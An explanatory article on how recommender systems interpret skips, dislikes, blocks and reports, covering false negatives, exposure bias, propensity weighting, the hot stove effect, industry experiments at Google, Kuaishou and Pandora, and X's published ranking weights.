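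Suppose that a listener would like 500 of a service's 10,000 songs but has played only 100 of those 500 and nothing else. They would like 400 of the 9,900 unplayed songs, so if the system picks unplayed songs at random and labels them as disliked, about 4% of those labels will be wrong. These mislabeled songs are called *false negatives*. Some training methods concentrate on "hard" negatives, the unplayed items that the model currently scores highly, which are also the ones the listener is most likely to enjoy. In *Correct and Weight*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a common training loss does this automatically, because the weight of each negative grows exponentially with its score. In a typical form of that loss, with an illustrative "temperature" setting of 0.1, an unplayed song that scores 0.3 higher than another has about 20 times the weight.

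Yin and colleagues correct for false negatives by treating the random sample as a mixture. If a share *π* of the catalogue would please a user, then

$$p_{\text{random}} = \pi\, p_{\text{liked}} + (1 - \pi)\, p_{\text{not liked}}$$

where each *p* is the distribution of items of that kind. The system can sample from the first two distributions and solve for the third. Suppose that *π* is 10%, and that the average penalty in training is 0.30 for random items and 0.80 for items the user is known to like. The average penalty for items they don't like must then be (0.30 − 0.08) / 0.9, or about 0.24, and the corrected loss uses that figure. The method also moves weight from uncertain negatives to those with confidently low scores. It consistently beat other losses on four large datasets.

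The correction relies on an estimate of *π* and assumes that the liked items a person has found resemble those they haven't. The change in weights could also entrench a mistake. If the model wrongly gives jazz a low score for a listener, the method treats unplayed jazz as a confident negative and gives it more weight.

Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, look for independent evidence before they call anything a negative. They studied nine business products and 10,000 customer-support contacts. When a company offers a customer a product, it can observe whether the customer buys it within 30 days, but it learns nothing about products it did not offer. Rajpal and colleagues search the observed outcomes for rules such as "customers with a low balance and low direct deposits seldom buy this product". They keep a rule only if

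- enough customers fit it,
- the fall in purchases is unlikely to be chance,
- it adds something to a simpler rule, and
- it is specific to the product rather than a sign of customers who buy little of anything.

The rules then identify likely negatives among customers who never received an offer.

When Rajpal and colleagues checked the method against held-back purchase outcomes, 94.9% of its negatives were correct. That figure partly reflects how common non-purchases are, and the method improved precision by 7.5% over simpler selection methods. Training on the selected negatives improved a standard measure of prediction quality by 12.5% compared with training on random ones, which is better evidence that the method is useful. But the check covers only customers who received an offer, and they may differ from those who didn't. Declining to buy within a month also doesn't show that a customer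 dislikes what was offered.

### Whether the person saw the item

A missing click is much easier to interpret if the system knows how likely the person was to have seen the item. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, split the probability of a click into two parts:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{wanted if seen})$$

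The table applies this to two invented posts.

| | Popular post | Obscure post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person sees it | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that they want it if they see it | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a click | 18% | 8% |
| Chance that they want it, given no click | 2% | 78% |

A system that ranks by clicks will put the popular post first, although the person is four times as likely to want the obscure one. A missing click lowers the chance that the person wants the popular post from 20% to 2%, but for the obscure post the chance only falls from 80% to 78%. The formula assumes that people click everything they see and want. People often pass over things they would enjoy, so the 2% is too low.

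Saito and colleagues used this model to examine a simple version of the 2008 method that gives every click the same extra weight. They showed that this version is guaranteed to estimate preferences without bias only if every user sees every item and the extra weight is removed.

A feed can record what it put on the screen, but other services have to estimate exposure. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) infers it from people's histories. For a listener who mostly played indie rock, its model treated an unplayed popular song, "Fireworks", as probably disliked rather than missed. Saito and colleagues object that this approach gives more weight to items with high exposure, which are mostly popular ones, and so predicts interest in rare items poorly.

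### Results passed over on the way to a click

Eye tracking gives the clearest evidence that someone saw an item. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the first result 74% of the time and the second 83%, but the fourth only 48% and the fifth 22%.

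Joachims and colleagues therefore proposed inferring that people prefer a result they click to any result above it that they didn't click. To test this rule, they had five judges rank the same results by how promising the summaries looked, without knowing Google's order. The rule agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

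In a second experiment with 22 participants, some unknowingly received Google's results with the top two swapped or the whole list reversed. The rule still agreed with the judges 83.1% of the time. Agreement fell to 78.2% when the judges assessed the full pages rather than the summaries, so misleading summaries probably prompted some of the clicks.

The position of the unclicked result matters because people trust the ranking. With results in the normal order, people who clicked just one of the top two chose the first in five of the seven cases where the judges thought the second was better. The sample is tiny, but the same tendency appeared when the top two results were swapped. Leaving a lower result unclicked may therefore just mean accepting Google's order, which people go against when they pass over a higher one.

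Passing over a search result, like skipping an item, is evidence only that the user preferred what they chose instead. One of the tasks was to find a map of Greyhound's bus routes, and a student who passed over a page about bus fares to reach the map had no reason to dislike bus fares. The same applies to someone who scrolls past three posts and opens the fourth.

### Correcting for what the system chose to show

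If a system knows how likely it was to observe each response, it can correct for the ones it tends to miss. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases the outcome is known only for those who received it. They borrow *inverse-propensity weighting* from medical statistics. The *propensity*, $P_{ui}$, is the probability of observing user *u*'s response to item *i*, and the method divides each observed error by it:

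$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

Here *U* and *I* are the numbers of users and items, and $\delta_{ui}$ is the error in the model's prediction. The result estimates the average error over all user-item pairs, including those the system never observed.

Suppose someone would love 100 films and hate another 100, but rates half of the first group and only 5% of the second. The service receives about 50 good ratings and 5 bad ones, so this person appears to love 91% of films. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each good rating twice and each bad one 20 times, which restores the true balance of 100 to 100.

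This weighting increases the variance of the estimate, especially when observations are rare. The number of bad ratings will often range from 3 to 7, and since each counts for 20, the estimated number of hated films will range from 60 to 140. Schnabel and colleagues also tested a version that divides by the total of the weights, which often reduces the variance but adds a small bias. Saito and colleagues, who adapted the approach to clicks, limit the weights of rare observations. This technique, called clipping, also reduces the variance but adds some bias.

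The gains can still be large. Schnabel and colleagues trained models on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves, and tested them on randomly selected songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test with 290 people rating coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. To estimate the propensities for the songs, they needed some ratings of randomly selected songs, which a service can get only by showing people things it would not otherwise recommend.

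The method also requires every pair of person and item to have some chance of being observed. If a service has stopped showing someone a topic altogether, the propensity for those pairs is zero and there are no observations to reweight.

### The hot stove effect

A recommender that drops a topic after a bad response stops collecting the evidence that could change its estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Anyone who learns by repeating what worked tends to reject options that at first seem worse than they are.

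Suppose a user enjoys 60% of cooking videos and skips the rest, and one skip removes the topic. The probability that the topic is gone after five showings is

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

Suppose a recommender removes a topic the first time the user skips an item from it. If the user enjoys 60% of the topic's items, the topic lasts two and a half showings on average. Even a topic with 90% enjoyable items has an 88% chance of being removed within 20 showings. The user likes both topics, but the mistake can't be detected from anything logged after the removal.

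This rule is deliberately extreme for a skip, but closer to normal practice for explicit dislikes. *CONREC* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that current systems typically filter out disliked items permanently.

Showing a topic less often, instead of removing it, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example that can be applied to videos. Suppose videos on a topic are worth 0 to a user on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The service shows two videos, then ten more if their average is positive or only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the ten later videos bring the expected overall average down to 0.17, but if they average −1, the single later video raises it only to −0.67. Across all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.14 instead of 0, and 59% of the estimates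 are too low. Denrell proves that this kind of bias arises whenever a better first impression leads to more samples, although it fades as samples accumulate.

More careful statistics remove only part of the bias. A learner who uses Bayes' rule correctly accounts for the small sample size, and Denrell shows that the beliefs of such learners are right on average. But when values are normally distributed, most of these learners end up with an estimate below their starting one, and a minority with much higher estimates make up the difference. For a recommender, this would mean that many users see slightly too little of a topic, while for a few the service has a high, confident estimate of the topic's appeal.

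A recommender can revise a false dislike without showing the user the item again, because it also learns from other users. If people with similar histories enjoy cooking videos, the model may raise its estimate of how much someone who hasn't seen one in months would like them. This helps only if the service lets the new estimate override the user's earlier block, mute or skip, and it helps least with people whose tastes are unusual.

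### Why false interest is easier to correct

A system that wrongly infers an interest shows more of the topic, which produces new evidence about whether the user likes it. Suppose a user enjoys only 20% of golf videos but happens to like the first one. If the service shows five more, there is a 94% chance that the user will skip at least three. The user can also see that the feed has too much golf and complain, whereas nobody notices the cooking videos that never appear.

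New evidence corrects an error due to chance, but not one due to misreading behaviour. If a service mistakes horrified viewing for interest, it counts every further car crash the person watches as more evidence of interest. Hu and colleagues found many cases in which a television stayed on one channel for hours, perhaps while the viewer slept, and every hour added to the apparent interest. They therefore gave each successive programme less weight until the channel was changed, halving the weight of the third and cutting that of the fifth almost to nothing.

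Poor alternatives can also make a false interest hard to detect, as with the user who could choose only between two grim news videos. In Joachims and colleagues' experiment, people who received Google's results in reverse order clicked on less relevant results because the better ones were further down.

### Giving rejected topics another chance

The simplest remedy is to wait for more evidence. Suppose the service shows five cooking videos before deciding, and removes the topic only if the user skips at least three. For a user who enjoys 60% of cooking videos, the chance of losing the topic falls from 92% to 32%. The drawback is that someone who hates cooking has to skip five videos instead of one.

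*Exploration* means occasionally showing items that rank poorly under the current estimates. It keeps propensities above zero and gives the system a chance to correct false dislikes. But a person who watches 200 videos a day, with just one in 200 reserved for a topic they rejected, will see that topic about 365 times a year. Denrell and March point out more generally that protection against rejecting good options also makes people persist with bad ones.

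A service can also let old negatives *decay*. In the music example, pressing the dislike button lowered the probability that a user likes a song from 70% to 10%. If the strength of that evidence (measured on a logarithmic scale) halves every three months, the probability rises to 34% after three months and 52% after six, even if the user does nothing. This is reasonable for someone who had heard the song too often, but bad for someone who gave up gambling and pressed "Not interested" on betting videos, because the service will gradually become more likely to show them again.

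Both remedies suit skips, which people often make for passing reasons and can easily repeat, but not blocks or muted keywords, where an unwanted reappearance may do real harm. When someone presses "Not interested", a service could reasonably wait a while and then test neighbouring topics, but not the refused one. An editable list of past refusals would let people change their minds without first seeing another betting video.

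## Experiments that train recommenders on dislikes and skips

In 2023, Google and Kuaishou both published live tests of recommenders trained on what people reject. These were A/B tests, in which random groups of users receive different versions of a system. Most later work has been offline, meaning researchers check a model's predictions against old logs. Training on dislikes and skips usually improves the measured results, but the gains depend heavily on how the model uses these signals.

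### Google's "not-to-recommend" loss

Retrieval models usually learn only which items people responded to well, and leave dislikes to the ranking stage. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, changed this on a Google short-form content platform with billions of users. Their model computes a score *z* for each item from the user's history, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one across the catalogue:

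$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For an item that the user responded to well, standard training minimises −log *p*, which pushes *p* towards 1. For a disliked or skipped item, Wang and colleagues minimise −log(1 − *p*), which they call the "not-to-recommend" loss. The full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i \in \text{positive}} r_i \log p_i \; - \sum_{i \in \text{negative}} w_i \log(1 - p_i)$$

where engineers choose the weights *r* and *w*.

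It might seem simpler to keep the standard loss and give disliked items a negative weight. Each dislike would then add *w* log *p* to the loss. Training could lower that term for ever, because log *p* falls towards minus infinity as *p* approaches zero. The derivatives show the difference:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[w \log p\right] = \frac{w}{p} \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dp}\left[-w \log(1-p)\right] = \frac{w}{1-p}$$

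With a weight of 1, both derivatives equal 2 when *p* is 0.5. When *p* is one in a million, which is normal in a huge catalogue, the negative-weight derivative is a million and the not-to-recommend derivative is almost exactly 1.

Training adjusts an item's score *z* rather than its probability *p*. Since *dp/dz* = *p*(1 − *p*), the slope with respect to the score is *w*(1 − *p*) for the negative-weight loss and *wp* for the not-to-recommend loss. The negative-weight slope no longer grows without bound, but it stays close to *w* however unlikely the item becomes, so training keeps pushing down items that the system would never have recommended. The not-to-recommend slope falls to zero as the item becomes less likely, so with this loss a dislike changes the model most when the model was likely to recommend the item.

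Wang and colleagues tested several ways of using dislikes on the platform's homepage. They also ran a simulation, because a live test can't isolate how the system responds to a single dislike. Each simulated user consumed 49 recommended items at random. At the 50th, the simulation split into two branches with identical histories. The user watched the item for a long time in both branches, but pressed dislike afterward in only one. Wang and colleagues compared the next recommendations in the two branches over 2,000 runs.

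| How the retrieval model used dislikes | Change in live dislike rate | Change in similar content after a simulated dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Baseline | None |
| Left disliked items out of the user's history | −0.84% | Not reported |
| As input features | −0.34% (not significant) | −22.7% |
| As input features and training labels | −2.44% | −60.8% |

A model that uses dislikes only as input features is still trained to predict positive behaviour. It can learn that people engage less with similar items after a dislike, which explains the 22.7%, but its training doesn't directly penalise it for recommending something unwanted.

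The simulated user is like a person who watches a video of a car crash to the end and then rejects it. Training with dislikes as labels reduced the share of the next recommendations from the same content cluster by about three fifths, and the share from the same creator by 64.1%. These reductions are substantial, but about two fifths of the similar videos would still reach the ranking stage.

The live effect is much smaller, probably because people often dislike videos that are unlike any they have rejected before. A system that responds to dislikes can do more to prevent repeats, and repeat dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. On the platform's immersive feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10%. A model's estimate of satisfied viewing on that feed did not change, but its estimate of unsatisfied viewing fell by 0.35%.

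In a separate test on the immersive feed, Wang and colleagues used skips as negative labels. "Overall user enjoyment", a metric they do not define, rose by 0.40%, and repeat skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The number of people who spent at least an hour a day on the platform rose by 0.61%, which is clearly good for Google but less clearly good for users, some of whom may have meant to stop sooner.

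### Short views at Kuaishou

Skips can also make a recommender worse. In offline tests, Pan and colleagues added skipped videos to the random negatives that a standard model learns from. The model's accuracy fell even after careful tuning, apparently because skipped videos often resemble liked ones. Pan and colleagues addressed this by dividing each person's taste into several "sub-interests", which might reflect a video's style, creator or music. A skip can then count against one sub-interest without counting against everything else in the video.

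Several of the same researchers tested a different design on Kuaishou itself. Pan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, defined three kinds of viewing:

- a negative view lasted less than three seconds,
- a positive view lasted longer than half of other people's views of the same video, and
- a stronger positive view lasted longer than 60% of them.

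The ranking model receives a person's past videos with these labels attached and predicts all three kinds of viewing for each new candidate video. The three predictions use the same set of neural networks but combine their outputs in different proportions, so data about long views can also improve the prediction of short ones. The final score gives the short-view prediction a negative weight.

The A/B test ran for seven days on 5% of users. The number of active users rose by 0.055% and viewing time by 0.160%, while use of the "reduce similar videos" function fell by 0.251%. Platforms take changes this small seriously. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026), which describes a test on another large app, calls a 0.04% rise in active days highly significant for a mature product.

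The test also included a satisfaction questionnaire, in which dislikes fell by 1.552%. Another result is unclear because the text describes a 0.089% fall in negative answers, while the table lists 0.089% as a rise in a ratio of positive to negative feedback. The paper gives no confidence intervals for any of these figures.

The gains are also hard to attribute to short views, because the comparison system lacked the whole component that processes labelled histories. That removed the two positive labels along with the negative one. A cleaner test would have removed only the short views.

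Requests for fewer similar videos fell by 2.182% on the app's two-column page, where people choose which video to watch, but by only 0.093% on the page that shows one video at a time. One might have expected a larger drop on the single-video page, because skipping is most common there.

Pan, Chang and their co-authors then followed more than 600,000 users over six months and found that those who gave more negative feedback received more varied recommendations, which they attribute to the model adjusting to the feedback. But this part of the study had no comparison group, and people with more varied feeds may just see more videos they dislike.

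### Rejected songs and random songs

Real rejections are most useful when a recommender has to choose between similar items. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, 2024) studied this problem at SiriusXM, which owns the internet radio service Pandora. Every song on a jazz station is likely to be jazz, so a model that can only tell jazz from heavy metal isn't much help in choosing between them.

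They trained a model to score a song that a listener had liked above a negative example. The usual negative would be a random song. Mei and colleagues instead looked for a song that the same listener had rejected, in this order of preference:

1. a thumbs-down on the same station that day,
2. a skip on the same station that day,
3. any later thumbs-down,
4. any later skip, and
5. a random song, if there was nothing else.

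They tested the model on pairs of songs from the following month, one with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down from the same listener on the same station. They measured how often the model scored the liked song higher. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right.

Using real negative feedback both as training negatives and in the listener's history raised accuracy by about 6% and cut training time by about 60%. Removing it from the training negatives lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on Pandora's data and by 5.4 on a public Spotify dataset, while removing it from the history lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

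With random songs as the wrong answers, the models with and without real negatives both scored above 99%, so a test that used only random songs would not have shown the improvement. More generally, an easy offline test can make a crude model look as if it needs no more work.

Mei and colleagues also tried to imitate real rejections by drawing many random songs and training on the one that the model scored highest. Accuracy improved until they were drawing about 1,000 songs at a time, then declined, probably because more of the highest-scoring songs were false negatives. Even at its best, this method did worse than training on real rejections.

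However, as the model used more real negatives, it ranked liked songs lower in the whole catalogue as well as rejected ones. This may help explain why skips hurt accuracy in Pan and colleagues' offline tests, since lowering a skipped item's rank can also lower the ranks of similar liked items. Mei and colleagues suggest using few real negatives in retrieval, where the system should find everything a listener might like, and more in ranking, where it has to choose between similar songs.

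Their model learned an embedding for each type of feedback, and the one for skips was much closer to the one for thumbs-down (a similarity of 0.82, where 1 is identical) than to the one for thumbs-up (0.16). This suggests that skips on Pandora are mostly negative, although the model still treated them differently from a thumbs-down. About 32% of Pandora users in the data skipped songs but never gave a thumbs-up, so a model that accepts skips can personalise stations for people it would otherwise have no feedback from.

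### Skips as part of a person's history

A large model for predicting clicks typically receives an ordered list of items that the person liked. Cheng and colleagues at Tencent tested replacing half of that list with recent rejections. The list stays the same length, usually 100 items, so the model needs almost no extra computation to run.

The model needs to know which items the person rejected. The simplest method adds the same learned "negative" marker to each of them. Cheng and colleagues also developed a more flexible version, which compares each past item with the candidate that the system is considering:

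$$h'_k = h_k + s_k\,(2g_k - 1) \odot e_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the embedding of past item *k*, $e_k$ represents the comparison between that item and the candidate, and $s_k$ is +1 for a liked item and −1 for a rejected one. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The model computes the gate $g_k$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the item, the comparison and the type of feedback. The entries of $2g_k - 1$ can be positive or negative, so the same skip can count for one candidate and against another.

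The experiments covered five model designs on two Kuaishou datasets and one from Tencent's advertising business. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Adding rejections to the histories improved AUC in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.9% to 9.6% with the gate. For one model on the KuaiRec dataset, AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.878 with the simple marker and to 0.885 with the gate, so most of that gain came from including the rejections.

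Cheng and colleagues ran several further tests to find out why this worked. On the two datasets with millions of items, replacing the rejected items with random ones made predictions worse than using a history of liked items alone. Assigning the positive and negative labels at random worsened predictions the most on every dataset. Recent rejections helped more than old ones, and the order of liked and rejected items also mattered. On KuaiRec, AUC fell by 0.022 when the list put all the liked items before the rejected ones, perhaps because a skip followed by a click on something similar gives information that neither act gives alone.

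These results are strong evidence that rejections help to predict behaviour, but "rejection" has a very broad meaning here. On KuaiRec, a view counted as positive only if the person watched for at least twice the video's length. All other views were negatives, so watching a video once from beginning to end apparently counted as a rejection. The model might be learning to distinguish mild from intense interest as much as liking from disliking. The tests were also offline, so they measured only prediction.

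### Predicting what someone will dislike

Chen and colleagues built a model, CoNRec, to predict dislikes directly. It uses data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and generates a list of products that a person is likely to mark "not interested".

The next product a person will dislike is a poor training target. Only 7% of next dislikes were in the category the user disliked most, and 17% were in their top four. The site has usually filtered out the products people dislike most, so their next dislike depends largely on what the site still shows them. Chen and colleagues therefore used all the dislikes from the following seven days as the target, which raised the coverage of the top four categories to 48%. Adding products that tend to attract dislikes from the same people raised it to 64%.

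CoNRec starts from Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and learns in several steps. It first learns a short code for each product, based on the product's title and picture. It then practises on four million multiple-choice questions, each of which asks which of four products a user disliked, when the user had bought the other three. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for generating products similar to those in the target set and penalises it for generating products similar to ones the user later responded to well:

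$$\text{reward} = \max_{i \in \text{disliked}} \text{sim}(\text{output}, i) - \gamma \max_{t \in \text{liked}} \text{sim}(\text{output}, t)$$

The number *γ* sets the size of the penalty. In this last stage, the model first receives only three days of dislikes, then all the user's dislikes, and finally their positive history. Chen and colleagues introduced the positive history last because it is generally at least five times as long and can drown out the dislikes. When they gave both histories to an earlier model, its success rate at predicting the next dislike almost halved.

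Given 20 products that a user had seen on the same day, CoNRec identified the one disliked product 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best competing model and 5% for guessing. Generating dislikes from the whole catalogue is much harder. CoNRec's 20 suggestions included a product that the user disliked in the next week in only 4.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the best competitor.

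Chen and colleagues propose filtering out any product too similar to a predicted dislike. This is less crude than blocking a whole category after one press, but none of their five measures counts how many wanted products the filter would remove.

### Language models that interpret logs and requests

A language model could also summarise someone's interests in words, which the person could read and correct. Fostiropoulos and colleagues at Meta created GISTBench to test whether such summaries are supported by the evidence. Their main dataset contains synthetic users, each assembled from the viewing histories of at least ten real people with similar interests. A language model receives a history of likes, long views and skips, and has to list the user's interests and the videos that support each one.

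An interest passes if its evidence includes at least two deliberate positive acts (such as likes), three long views, or one deliberate act and two long views. The evidence can also include up to three skips. The prompt gives the model these rules, so the benchmark tests whether the model can apply a sensible policy on skips, not whether it can work out what a skip means.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested 11 models, scoring each on how many of the interests it listed were well supported and how many of the discoverable interests it found. On the synthetic users, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored highest, with 67.8 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 59.7, Claude 4.6 scored 50.1 and the smallest models scored about 15. Most models were better at avoiding unsupported interests than at finding all the real ones.

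Inferred interests usually failed because they had too little positive evidence. Too many skips or dislikes contributed to 1% to 23% of failures, depending on the model. Misreading skips was therefore a smaller problem than inferring false interests from one or two views.

The researchers also compared summaries from eight of the models with what 593 real users said they were interested in. Between 43% and 62% of the inferred interests matched. Some of the rest may be real interests that people forgot to mention, but a platform should be cautious about acting on such a list without letting the user edit it.

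Meta has also built a system that lets people explain their dislikes, described in *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A language model suggests specific reasons that a person can tap, such as a post's sub-topic or style, and people can also type or speak requests such as "less clickbait". The system stores these in an editable profile, scores each candidate post against the profile, and removes posts that score too low. It ranks the rest by a mixture of that score and predicted engagement. Xu and colleagues report that the system improved the feed's relevance and users' sentiment in live tests. It lets people show how far a dislike extends, but only if they take the trouble to answer.

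### Capping the share of unwanted items

De Toni and colleagues use a statistical method called *conformal risk control* to cap the expected share of unwanted videos, whereas the methods described so far don't guarantee users any particular result. Their method works with any existing recommender and doesn't require retraining.

The recommender gives each video a score, and the method removes videos below a threshold *λ*. To choose the threshold, it uses a calibration set of *n* past users whose flags are known. For each possible threshold, it calculates $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, the average share of flagged videos in the lists that these users would have received. If the target is a share of at most *α*, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

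$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1/(*n* + 1) allows for the possibility that the next user flags everything. If the target is 1% and there are 999 calibration users, the average share of flagged videos in their lists must be no more than about 0.9%. With only 99 calibration users, this allowance takes up the whole 1%, so their lists would have to contain no flagged videos.

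The guarantee mainly requires that new users resemble the calibration users and that raising the threshold never increases the share of unwanted videos. The recommender doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one will have to remove more videos to meet the target, possibly all of them.

De Toni and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the removed videos with ones the user had already watched and not flagged. This can break the guarantee, because people occasionally flag a video on the second viewing, so the researchers reused only videos the person had watched for more than a minimum share of their length.

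They tested both versions on Kuaishou data from 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, with lists of 20 recommendations. Both versions met the targets for reducing unwanted videos. As the targets became stricter, ranking quality fell steeply with removal and less with replacement. When they allowed any unflagged video as a replacement, including ones with no watch time, the method missed its targets. Requiring some watch time fixed the problem, but stricter watch-time requirements left too few videos to fill the lists.

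Watch time is a weak safety check because it barely distinguishes flagged videos from unflagged ones on Kuaishou. Someone who watches a car crash in horror and doesn't flag it could see the same video again as a "safe" replacement. Liked or saved videos would be a better source of replacements, as De Toni and colleagues suggest.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so one user may see far more unwanted videos than the target while another sees none. The method sets a single threshold for everyone, and people who flag a lot have a disproportionate effect on it, so it may remove more than necessary for people who flag little. De Toni and colleagues suggest calculating separate thresholds for users with enough data, but most people flag too rarely to qualify.

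### What a lower dislike rate can mean

Almost all these experiments judge success by behaviour that the platform records, and a change in behaviour can have several causes. If we ignore accidental presses, the dislike rate is the product of two things:

$$P(\text{dislike}) = P(\text{unwanted}) \times P(\text{press} \mid \text{unwanted})$$

Suppose that 10% of recommendations are unwanted and people press the button on 1% of those. Google's 2.44% fall could mean that the unwanted share dropped from 10% to 9.76%, or that it stayed at 10% and people became slightly less likely to press the button.

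A randomised test rules out some of these alternatives. If everyone gradually stops believing that the button works, the dislike rate falls in both groups and the difference between them stays the same. But the new system may affect how often people press the button. If they notice that it works, they may use it more, which would hide part of the improvement. If the most annoyed users leave, the number of dislikes falls because those users are no longer pressing the button.

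Google's homepage test shows how hard it is to exclude this last possibility. The number of people who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by 0.14%. Wang and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign of a better experience, especially as they had not trained the model on dismissals. But if fewer than about 7% of viewers ever dismiss anything, the loss of viewers could account for the whole fall in dismissers, provided that everyone who left was a dismisser. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but the overall figures can't rule it out.

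An average also doesn't show who benefits. A 2.44% fall in dislikes could mean slightly fewer for everyone or far fewer for a small group. Most Kuaishou users flag nothing in a given month, so a fall in flags is weak evidence that the feed improved for most people.

Surveys are a partial solution. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from questionnaire answers as well as behaviour. In a seven-day live test, satisfied answers and engagement rose, and dissatisfied answers fell. Outside researchers can check some effects without the platform's data. Kaplan and colleagues did this for TikTok and found that skips reduced the number of videos on a topic and that explicit signals reduced it further.

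Surveys about the feed and audits of this kind would miss videos that a person would have enjoyed but never saw. A platform could estimate how many false dislikes a new system creates by showing users a random sample of suppressed videos and asking whether they wanted them. Neither Google nor Kuaishou reports doing this.

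## How X weighs blocks, mutes and reports

In August 2026, X published the numbers its For You feed uses to weigh reports, mutes, blocks and presses of "Not interested" against likes and replies. Most other platforms keep the details of their ranking secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a predicted dislike counts against a predicted like.

### The rule and the weights

Like Meta, X scores each post by a weighted combination of predicted engagements. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, the ranking model makes about 60 separate predictions for each pair of a viewer and a post. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that this viewer will reply or mute the author, and a few are amounts, such as seconds of viewing. The score is

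$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction for action *k* and $w_k$ is its weight.

The table gives the main weights. The 2026 weights come from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The earlier weights come from Social Media Today for positive actions and PostEverywhere for negative ones. The last column gives the probability at which each action adds or subtracts 0.025 points under the 2026 weights.

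| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight | Probability worth 0.025 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Copy the post's link | – | 20 | 0.125% |
| Block the author | −74 (shared) | −31.2 | 0.080% |
| "Not interested" | −74 (shared) | −43.2 | 0.058% |
| Mute the author | −74 (shared) | −58.8 | 0.043% |
| Report | −369 | −234 | 0.011% |

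In 2023 a single prediction covered blocks, mutes and requests to see a post less often, so X could not weight them separately. X has since split them up. It has also cut the weight of a reply by a larger proportion than that of a report. A report now weighs 47 times as much as a reply, up from 27, but 468 times as much as a like, down from 738. These comparisons are loose because X has also replaced the model that makes the predictions.

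Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Leaving out every other action, the score is

$$0.05 \times 0.5 - 0.0001 \times 234 = 0.025 - 0.0234 = 0.0016$$

A 0.01% chance of a report almost cancels a 5% chance of a like. If the chance of a report doubles to 0.02%, the total falls to −0.0218.

Posts with negative total scores stay in the ranking. The code maps their scores to a narrow band just above zero, which keeps these posts in order but puts them below all the others. Few people will see them, because the system starts with a few thousand candidates and keeps only 50 after scoring.

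### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

Each weight in the formula multiplies a prediction about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received. After the August release, many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because dividing the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) gives 468.

A post with 468 likes and one report can score differently for two viewers who each have a 5% chance of liking it. If the first viewer has a 0.001% chance of reporting it, it scores about 0.023 for that viewer. If the second has a 0.05% chance, it scores −0.092. The post could therefore appear in the first viewer's feed but will probably be missing from the second's.

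The number 468 is an exchange rate between two predictions for the same viewer. A rise of 0.01 percentage points in the predicted chance of a report cancels a rise of 4.68 points in the predicted chance of a like. Past reports can still affect a post indirectly, since the model may learn from them and moderators may act on them, so *A Like Is Worth 0.5* does not conclude that coordinated reporting has no effect. Even after explaining the difference between predicted and counted acts, Foreground Digital confuses the two by warning that one report or mute outweighs "a big pile of likes".

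According to a comment in the code, X's weights reflect both how much it values an action and how often people take it. A rare action needs a large weight to have any influence, as with "see less" in Meta's formula. So the ratio also doesn't mean that X considers a report 468 times as bad as a like is good.

Suppose viewers like 2% of the posts they see and report 0.004% (both rates are invented). The average like term is then 0.01 and the average report term is −0.0094, so the weight of −234 gives reports about as much influence as likes. X has not published the real rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that weight reflects how rare reports are and how much reflects a judgement about harm.

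### What a block or mute changes

Before scoring, the hard filter removes posts from accounts the viewer has already blocked, so the weight of −31.2 applies only to posts from other accounts. The weight multiplies the chance that the viewer will block the account that posted.

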